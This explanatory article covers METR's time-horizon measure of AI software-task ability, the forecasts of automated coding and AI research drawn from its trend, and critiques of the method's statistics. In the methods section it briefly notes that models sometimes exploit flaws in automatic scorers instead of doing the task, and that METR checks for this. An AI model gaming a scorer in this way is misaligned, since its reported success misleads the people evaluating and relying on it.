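# The debate over extrapolating METR's time horizons to forecast transformative AI

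## What METR's time horizon measures

METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. Its best-known product is a chart that plots AI models' time horizons against their release dates. A model's *time horizon* is the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the same tasks. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has a time horizon of about two seconds; by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours. The growth in between has been close to exponential, and since 2025 forecasters have extrapolated it to predict the arrival of transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Critics have answered that the chart doesn't support such forecasts.

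*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon to address two problems with ordinary AI benchmarks. A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks solved, and 60% on one test has no fixed relation to 60% on another. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. A test that GPT-2 can partly pass is trivial for a 2025 model, and GPT-2 scores zero on a test hard enough to challenge the newer model. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts both models on one scale, in a unit people already understand.

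### How METR produces a horizon

METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running page of results, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. Like a new hire or a freelancer, they lack the background knowledge of someone who has worked on a project for years.

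For the original paper, METR used more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. It calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of only the successful attempts' times, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than the ordinary average does. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the human time is 60 minutes rather than 75. When METR lacks enough valid attempts, it uses an expert's estimate. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR used such estimates for 29% of the tasks in the collection it introduced in January 2026.

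Then the models attempt the same tasks. A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. The model then works alone within a limit on time and text. Because a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, METR repeats each task, with about eight runs in the original paper and six in its later practice. An automatic scorer marks each run. Some tasks produce a graded score, such as how much faster a program now runs. For these, METR sets a pass mark at a human level of performance, so every run counts as a success or a failure. Human reviewers also check whether the model in a suspicious run exploited a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the work.

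METR now has, for each model, a list of successes and failures on tasks of known human time. To this list it fits a curve, which Nguyen and Fithian write as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the human time of a task and p is the model's probability of success on tasks of that length. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is zero when the two are equally likely and positive when success is more likely. Logistic regression finds the α and β that best fit the model's record. A higher α raises the whole curve, while β sets its steepness, because each doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds by β.

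The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero. Setting α − β · log₂(t) = 0 gives log₂(t) = α/β, so t = 2^(α/β).

Horizons at other success rates come from the same curve. If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6, its 80% horizon can be calculated from the odds. An 80% chance of success means four successes for each failure, so the log-odds must be log 4, or about 1.39. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so the task has to be halved 1.39/0.6 ≈ 2.31 times, which shortens it by a factor of 2^2.31, or about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about 12 minutes. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so its log-odds are −1.2 and the model should succeed about 23% of the time. The slope in this example is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which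 corresponds to a β between roughly 0.54 and 0.69.

The curve averages over tasks that differ a good deal from one another. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the variation in its success at this length therefore comes from differences between tasks rather than from chance on each attempt.

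METR's method adapts item response theory, which statisticians use in educational testing to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR estimates models' ability in this way but measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which is broadly true. When Kwa and colleagues regressed the models' average success rate on the logarithm of human time, they got an R² of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect fit). However, Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty for models hardly rises across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

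Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, the period over which the best models' horizon doubles. METR uses release dates only in this step, so the exponential growth is, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, something METR observed and not an assumption built into the horizons.

### What the number does not mean

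A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 27 hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next fault.

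Handing a model every task shorter than its horizon would also be a mistake. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, pointed out in a METR note of January 2026 that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are costly or hard to spot. The model in the example above, with its one-hour horizon, would reach 98% only on tasks of about 40 seconds if its curve held that far out, and nobody knows whether it would. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with almost no faulty tasks among them. METR's whole collection has fewer than 300 tasks. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model may need help half as often but take up more of a person's time on each occasion, as its remaining failures will be more complex.

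Finally, the time horizon depends on the kind of work being measured, so "the time horizon of AI" is shorthand for the time horizon on METR's tasks. METR has applied the same method outside software and found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, such as operating a program through its on-screen buttons.

### The tasks

The March 2025 collection, Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, all rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps of a software developer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. Without these very short tasks, METR could hardly have measured the pre-2023 models that make up the early part of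 the trend.

The examples that Kwa and colleagues give show how much the work changes along the scale:

- At three seconds, the task is to pick out the shell script from four file names.
- At one minute, it is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia.
- At nine minutes, it is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.
- At 56 minutes, it is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.
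- At eight hours, it is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, with a thirtyfold gain as the target, by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

In January 2026, METR replaced this collection with Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The new version added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53, many because the description was confusing or the scorer had errors. It has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, up from 14.

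Nearly all of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained, so a newcomer can do them from the instructions alone, and they have clear criteria that a program can check. METR chose such tasks so that people and models would face the same problem and nobody would have to judge thousands of runs by hand. But the tasks leave out most of what makes a job messy, such as unclear goals, colleagues and changing conditions.

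### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

When METR published its first results in March 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. (METR's later table for the same collection gives 56.) A revised version of the paper added OpenAI's o3, released a month later, at 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or about every seven months, which is a factor of 3.4 a year. The 80% horizon had doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. o3 was clearly above the long-run trend, which suggested that progress had sped up in 2024.

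Time Horizon 1.1 strengthened that suggestion. The long-run doubling time stayed at about seven months, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 on the old ones. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. The horizon grows about sevenfold in a year at 131 days and about seventeenfold at 89, so a forecast that extends the trend depends heavily on the starting date. METR traced the shorter doubling time to changes in the estimates for both older and newer models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in the new table, at 320 minutes.

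Within weeks, the new tasks were also becoming too easy for the best models. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had guessed in January that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year, took the result as a sign that this guess was too low. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was imprecise because there were too few tasks that the best models could not do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, describes version 1.1 as "nearly saturated", and in May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

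METR addressed this with a third task collection, Time Horizon 2, in November 2026. It added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The models did less well on tests of judgment. That doubling time, roughly 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. It is much faster than the trend METR announced in March 2025 and falls between the two recent rates from version 1.1, so the November data confirm the faster pace but don't show further acceleration.

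People who accept these measurements still disagree about their use. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, extrapolates the trend to forecast dates and has called METR's collection "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). METR treats the trend as a sound finding about a narrow set of skills, and Kwa, in the METR note, calls it "fraught" to speculate about what a horizon of months or years would bring. Nathan Witkin, in the Transformer essay, and Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), reject the chart as evidence about timelines. Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic, and Naam that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research work.

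## The case for projecting the trend, and the dates forecasters draw from it

The basic argument for projecting the trend is its track record. Time horizons have grown from GPT-2's two seconds to 27 hours in under eight years, which is more than 15 doublings. That growth spans many models from competing companies, and it has sped up. Anyone who expects it to stop soon has to explain why it would stop now when it didn't stop at one minute or one hour.

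Forecasters who use the trend also think the alternatives are worse. The AI Futures Project made this case in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presented its main forecasting model. Experts disagree too much to defer to. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. An older method estimates how much computing power it would take to match the human brain, and a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra used it to reach a median of 2050. METR's data directly measure what AI systems can do, without relying on neuroscience. And because METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, an employer can picture what it would mean for AI to do month-long tasks.

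Supporters also argue that cautious forecasts keep turning out too low, and they often cite Cotra's from January 2026, which is a poor example. The long-run trend then pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40, in case growth had sped up. Weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's collection that take people more than eight hours, and by March Cotra's guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. The best public models measured in November reached 27 hours, just above the January median and far below the March guess. METR had moved to harder tasks in between, so the comparison is loose, but the January forecast now looks better than Cotra thought in March.

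### From long software tasks to transformative AI

The argument for early dates depends on the use of AI in AI research, because a model that completes 27-hour programming tasks does not transform an economy by itself. In this argument, AI takes over more of the programming at AI companies as time horizons lengthen, until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

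Research then speeds up, because researchers can have their experiments built almost at once. The gain is limited because experiments also need computing power, and even a company with unlimited programmers would have to wait for chips. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* therefore also tracks *research taste*, the skill of choosing good directions and experiments and learning the right things from the results. When AI matches the best people at this too, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

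From there, AI improves AI. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but new ideas also get harder to find, so the next improvement takes more research effort. If the AI's research taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, every doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Otherwise, progress slows and depends on getting more chips. The project's simulations include both outcomes. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the model, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

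METR's trend bears directly only on the coding step. The later steps depend on estimates of research taste and of how much scarce computing power slows research, and the data for these estimates are much thinner. The modelers describe the final step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything else, as "very rough".

### The arithmetic

If the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate, it will grow from 27 hours to H hours after log₂(H/27) doublings, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait. A work-month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 6.2. The table starts from November 2026 and uses both the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and the long-run doubling time of seven months. Its last row is the 125-year horizon that Lifland, in late 2025, thought an Automated Coder would need. Its last column assumes that each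 doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings | 3.6 months each | 7 months each | 3.6 months, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 2.6 | 9 months (Aug 2027) | 18 months (May 2028) | 9 months (Aug 2027) |
| One work-year | 6.2 | 22 months (Sep 2028) | 43 months (Jun 2030) | 17 months (Apr 2028) |
| 125 work-years | 13.2 | 47 months (Oct 2030) | 92 months (Jul 2034) | 27 months (Feb 2029) |

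In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. Even at the slower rate, the time horizon METR measures would now reach one month almost two years before the end of that period.

But a one-month horizon is not an economic milestone, so to get from the trend to a date for automated coding, a forecaster has to assume which horizon counts as full automation and what shape the curve takes on the way there. In the table, raising the required horizon from one work-year to 125 adds about two years at the recent rate and four at the older one. The shape of the curve makes no visible difference over 2.6 doublings, but over 13 it shortens the wait by 20 months.

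The forecast date also depends on the success rate required. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, states his requirement as an 80% horizon. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, they will reach a given length 2 to 2.6 doublings after 50% horizons do, or seven to nine months later at the recent rate.

### Does the curve bend upward?

The AI Futures Project expects superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. One reason is that it expects AI to speed up the research that lengthens horizons. The second reason is more disputed and would apply even without that feedback. The project expects that some AI system will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Such a system's success rate would not fall to 50% at any task length, so its horizon would be infinite, and doublings at a constant pace would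 never reach an infinite horizon.

A toy model that the authors have pointed to shows how this could happen. Suppose that a person's achievement on a problem grows with time as h₀ + h·t, and an AI's as a₀ + a·t. The AI starts ahead, because it knows more and works faster (a₀ > h₀), but the person makes better use of extra time (h > a). The person catches up at

t* = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

and t* plays the part of the horizon. As the AI gets better at using time, a approaches h, the denominator shrinks toward zero and t* shoots upward. At a = h the person never catches up. The AI's abilities remain finite throughout, and only the crossing point has gone.

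In a discussion of the model on the AI Futures Project's site, a physicist called superexponential trends "unphysical". The physicist argued that a finite machine can do only finite tasks, and that chess programs kept improving at a steady rate long after they passed every human player. The toy model partly answers this, because a horizon compares AI with people rather than measuring a quantity of work. The physicist's other objections are harder to dismiss. Returns to extra thinking time usually diminish and then hit a ceiling, for machines and probably for people, so the straight lines are doubtful. An AI may also not need an infinite horizon to be superhuman. A programmer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it, so an AI that reliably handled ten-year tasks would be superhuman while its horizon was still finite and growing exponentially.

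Cotra offers a more practical reason to expect the trend to bend upward. Debugging a failing test is work for one person because each step depends on the last, but a month-long project can be split into pieces, and projects that take years nearly always can. If long projects could always be fully split up, AI agents able to do 80-hour tasks could organize themselves like a company and take on work of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

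The choice of curve had already drawn criticism in June 2025, when a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In the superexponential version of the timelines model released with *AI 2027*, each doubling took 10% less time than the previous one. If the first doubling takes d months, all the doublings together take d + 0.9d + 0.81d + …, which adds up to 10d. With d at 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite in 36 months, whatever its current length. An AI that could manage only one-second tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a 27-hour horizon. titotal argued that the forecast therefore came mostly from this assumption, though readers credited METR's data, and that the curve fitted the past badly when run backward. Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but kept superexponential growth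 as a possibility, for the reasons above. The objection to the 10% rule is sound as far as it goes, because a forecast that extrapolates from AI's current abilities should depend on them more than this one does.

The newer model is more complex but just as sensitive to the assumed shape of the curve. Thomas Kwa of METR has pointed out that changing the one parameter that sets this shape moves the model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

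### The AI Futures forecasts

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates its own research over the course of 2027. Its authors had formed their views and mostly finished writing before METR published its chart, though people often treat the scenario as a story based on that chart. Kokotajlo later recalled on the AI Futures Project's site that his median was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, both later than the scenario's 2027. The accompanying model's forecast for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2027 to 2028.

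The December 2025 model moved full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because the forecasters had revised it to show AI speeding up research less before that point. New data had a smaller effect. With Lifland's settings, the model gave late 2030. He moved this to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. His 10th-to-90th percentile range ran from 2027 to 2085.

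In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast dates earlier. It switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, added new models and shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because he was impressed by how useful Claude Opus 4.6 was, not because of the measured trend. At four months per doubling, that cut alone accounts for about six months, roughly a third of the shift in his median.

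By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost some confidence in the horizon as the main input. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the method has "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and because people disagree strongly about the curve's shape. They added two inputs, the leading AI company's revenue and *coding uplift* (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers), and gave uplift the most weight.

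The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. The method doesn't require infinite horizons and involves less guessing about the end point, but present uplift is hard to estimate. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4x in an April survey, while METR's study of developers found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought was too low. With the other estimates unchanged, reaching 20x would take 13 months from 4x and 33 months from 1.2x.

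Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date. But the authors chose the inputs themselves and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views. Their medians for the Automated Coder changed as follows.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 | – |
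| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The August ranges were much wider than the differences between the authors' estimates. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050.

Cautious forecasters have often underestimated the pace of AI progress, but the best-known bold forecast, AI 2027, overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of their scenario's pace, which would put the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%.

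### METR's assessment of Anthropic and the move to 2027

The largest revision came in November 2026, and time horizons had little to do with it. METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

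METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

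According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

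Five days after the assessment appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development, and name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. This is the later and more demanding of the two milestones, so the change is larger than a comparison with the table suggests. In August Kokotajlo's 50% date for it was the end of 2028. The group also puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

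They reached 2027 by several routes:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the growth in self-reported uplift gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gives February 2027, or a later date if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

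The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because these methods rely heavily on data from one company. They are also subject to METR's uncertainty. If Anthropic's true acceleration is 1.3, which would not surprise METR, and AI accounts for 80% of it, then the speed-up from AI is about 1.23. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, so a speed-up of 1.23 would give forecasters little reason to move any dates.

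Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought the finding should not have surprised anyone, since the companies had been describing such a speed-up for months. But he does not go as far as the new forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

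## How uncertain the horizons and their growth rate are

Any forecast that extends METR's trend depends on the longest current horizon and the doubling time, both estimated from METR's data. An error in the horizon shifts every forecast date by the same amount, while an error in the doubling time shifts later dates more because it applies to every doubling still to come. METR's data constrain the past doubling time much more tightly than any one model's horizon.

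### A single model's horizon

On its original tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote in METR's January note that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its upper end is 3.6 doublings above its lower end, and the best models' horizons take about 13 months to grow that much at the current rate.

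METR gets these intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws tasks at random from its collection, so that some drop out and others appear twice, and refits the curve each time. The interval is wide when the estimated horizon depends heavily on which tasks are drawn. For most earlier models, it extended about a factor of two in each direction. The newest models have wider intervals because they fail so few of METR's tasks. Version 1.1 of the collection had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours and none longer than 30.

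The original collection also had few tasks in the middle of the range. In December 2025 one critic counted just 14 between one and four hours, the range the best models were crossing that year, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Running each task several times adds limited information because the results tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, while METR's formula would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. The shortage of tasks is a good reason to ignore small gaps between rival models, but it is a weaker objection to the trend, which draws on tasks from one second to 30 hours.

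METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that a few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the collection, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from the five RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems.

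Horizon estimates also depend on which curve is fitted to the results. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there force a flatter curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% figure, so its headline numbers for early 2026 were probably somewhat high.

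### The human times

METR's intervals treat the human times as exact, as Witkin objected in Transformer, but those times are very uncertain. Only about four people attempt a typical task. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The times are expert estimates for 29% of all tasks and for most of the longer tasks in the original collection.

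Even random errors in task times inflate the horizons of models that solve the tasks with the longest recorded times, because many of those times will be too long by chance. METR's rough correction would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Witkin's more serious charge is that METR's human completion times are biased upward. METR recruited the people it timed for HCAST mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest, so anyone unlikely to be fastest earned more by working slowly. METR staff who watched 50 recordings saw that, on short tasks, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit. METR's own engineers also solved some issues from its code 5 to 18 times faster than contractors who were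 given the same issues.

METR agrees on its running results page that the human times are probably too long for an expert. But leaving out failed attempts biases the times downward. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours, and METR discards that information. Kwa says METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

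If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, and correcting the error would lower the line on METR's chart without changing its slope. Witkin replies that the errors are not uniform. A specialist might take far less time on a long task but could hardly save any on a very short one, so correcting the human times would lengthen the doubling time.

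Overstating task times by the same factor at every length would not change the trend, but an error that grows with task length could. Suppose that METR's recorded times are right for one-minute tasks, that specialists would need a fifth of the recorded time for eight-hour tasks, and that the correction grows evenly in between. The range from one minute to eight hours would then contain 6.6 doublings instead of 8.9, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 4.9 months. With a factor of 18 instead of five, it would become 6.8 months. Both factors come from engineers working on code they already knew, so they are probably much too large for self-contained tasks.

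ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested several of these weaknesses in late November. The analysis treats each human time as uncertain and carries the uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time:

- Including the uncertainty widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%.
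- A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time moves by less than 10% in every variation.

The full trend spans more than 15 doublings, so an error of about one doubling at either end changes the estimated doubling time very little. The recent trend spans fewer doublings, so the same error would change its estimate more. Kwa's note cites a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically off, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that the available data could not test. If METR's strongest people did the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short for a typical professional and real growth is faster than METR measured, which is the opposite of Witkin's conclusion.

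These errors shift forecasts by months, which is too little to turn a forecast of 2028 into one of 2040. A 2.3-fold error in the current horizon is 1.2 doublings, which moves a date by about four months at the current rate and about eight at the long-run rate. A 10% error in a 3.6-month doubling time moves the date for a one-work-year horizon by about two months and the date for a 125-work-year horizon by about five.

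### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of the time humans take with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that can rise steeply over one range of lengths and hardly at all over another. On groups of tasks left out of the fitting, its predictions were more accurate than those of the best version of METR's formula on all twelve of their measures.

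The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new method changes the estimates most for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and moves some outside METR's original confidence intervals. The old and new fits are nearly the same for the strongest models.

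The result matters most for tasks longer than the current ones, because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line past 30 hours. If it flattens again, horizons would shoot up with little improvement in the models, whereas a steep rise would make horizons stall even as the models kept getting better. A forecast that requires a horizon of 125 work-years depends on how difficulty rises with task length at lengths where nobody has measured it.

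### Will the faster pace last?

The choice between the long-run doubling time of seven months and the recent one of 3.6 months affects the forecast far more than any of the errors above. It shifts the projected date for reaching a 125-year horizon by nearly four years.

The evidence for the faster rate built up slowly. When METR first suggested a speed-up in March 2025, it had only six data points to support it, as the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* pointed out in early 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. METR's later estimates for recent models range from 89 to 131 days, at least as fast as Greenblatt's for 2025.

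Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress on METR's horizons had sped up, as had progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a mathematics index. The best fit across these three measures was two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that showed acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

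That points to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. AI companies began to use it much more heavily at about the time the trend steepened. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing power. Until then, a company can multiply the computing power it uses for this training several times over by moving chips from other work, but afterward that amount can grow only as fast as the company's total supply.

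The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues measured the 3.6-month doubling time. AI's help with research may also be a new cause of fast progress, and METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to it. Chip supply limits that help too, but better models can provide more of it without a larger share of the chips. The recent rate is therefore the better guide to the next year or so.

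Gregory Lewis, a critic whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, suspects that the 2024 speed-up is partly an artifact of the tasks. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, while most of the longer ones take many steps, so small gains in reliability compound. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task 36% of the time, but at 98% per step it will finish 67% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore look slow on short tasks and fast on long ones, and the trend steepens at about the point where the best models moved from short tasks to long ones. Even if Lewis is right, his explanation is no reason to return to the seven-month rate, because all future progress on METR's scale will be on long tasks.

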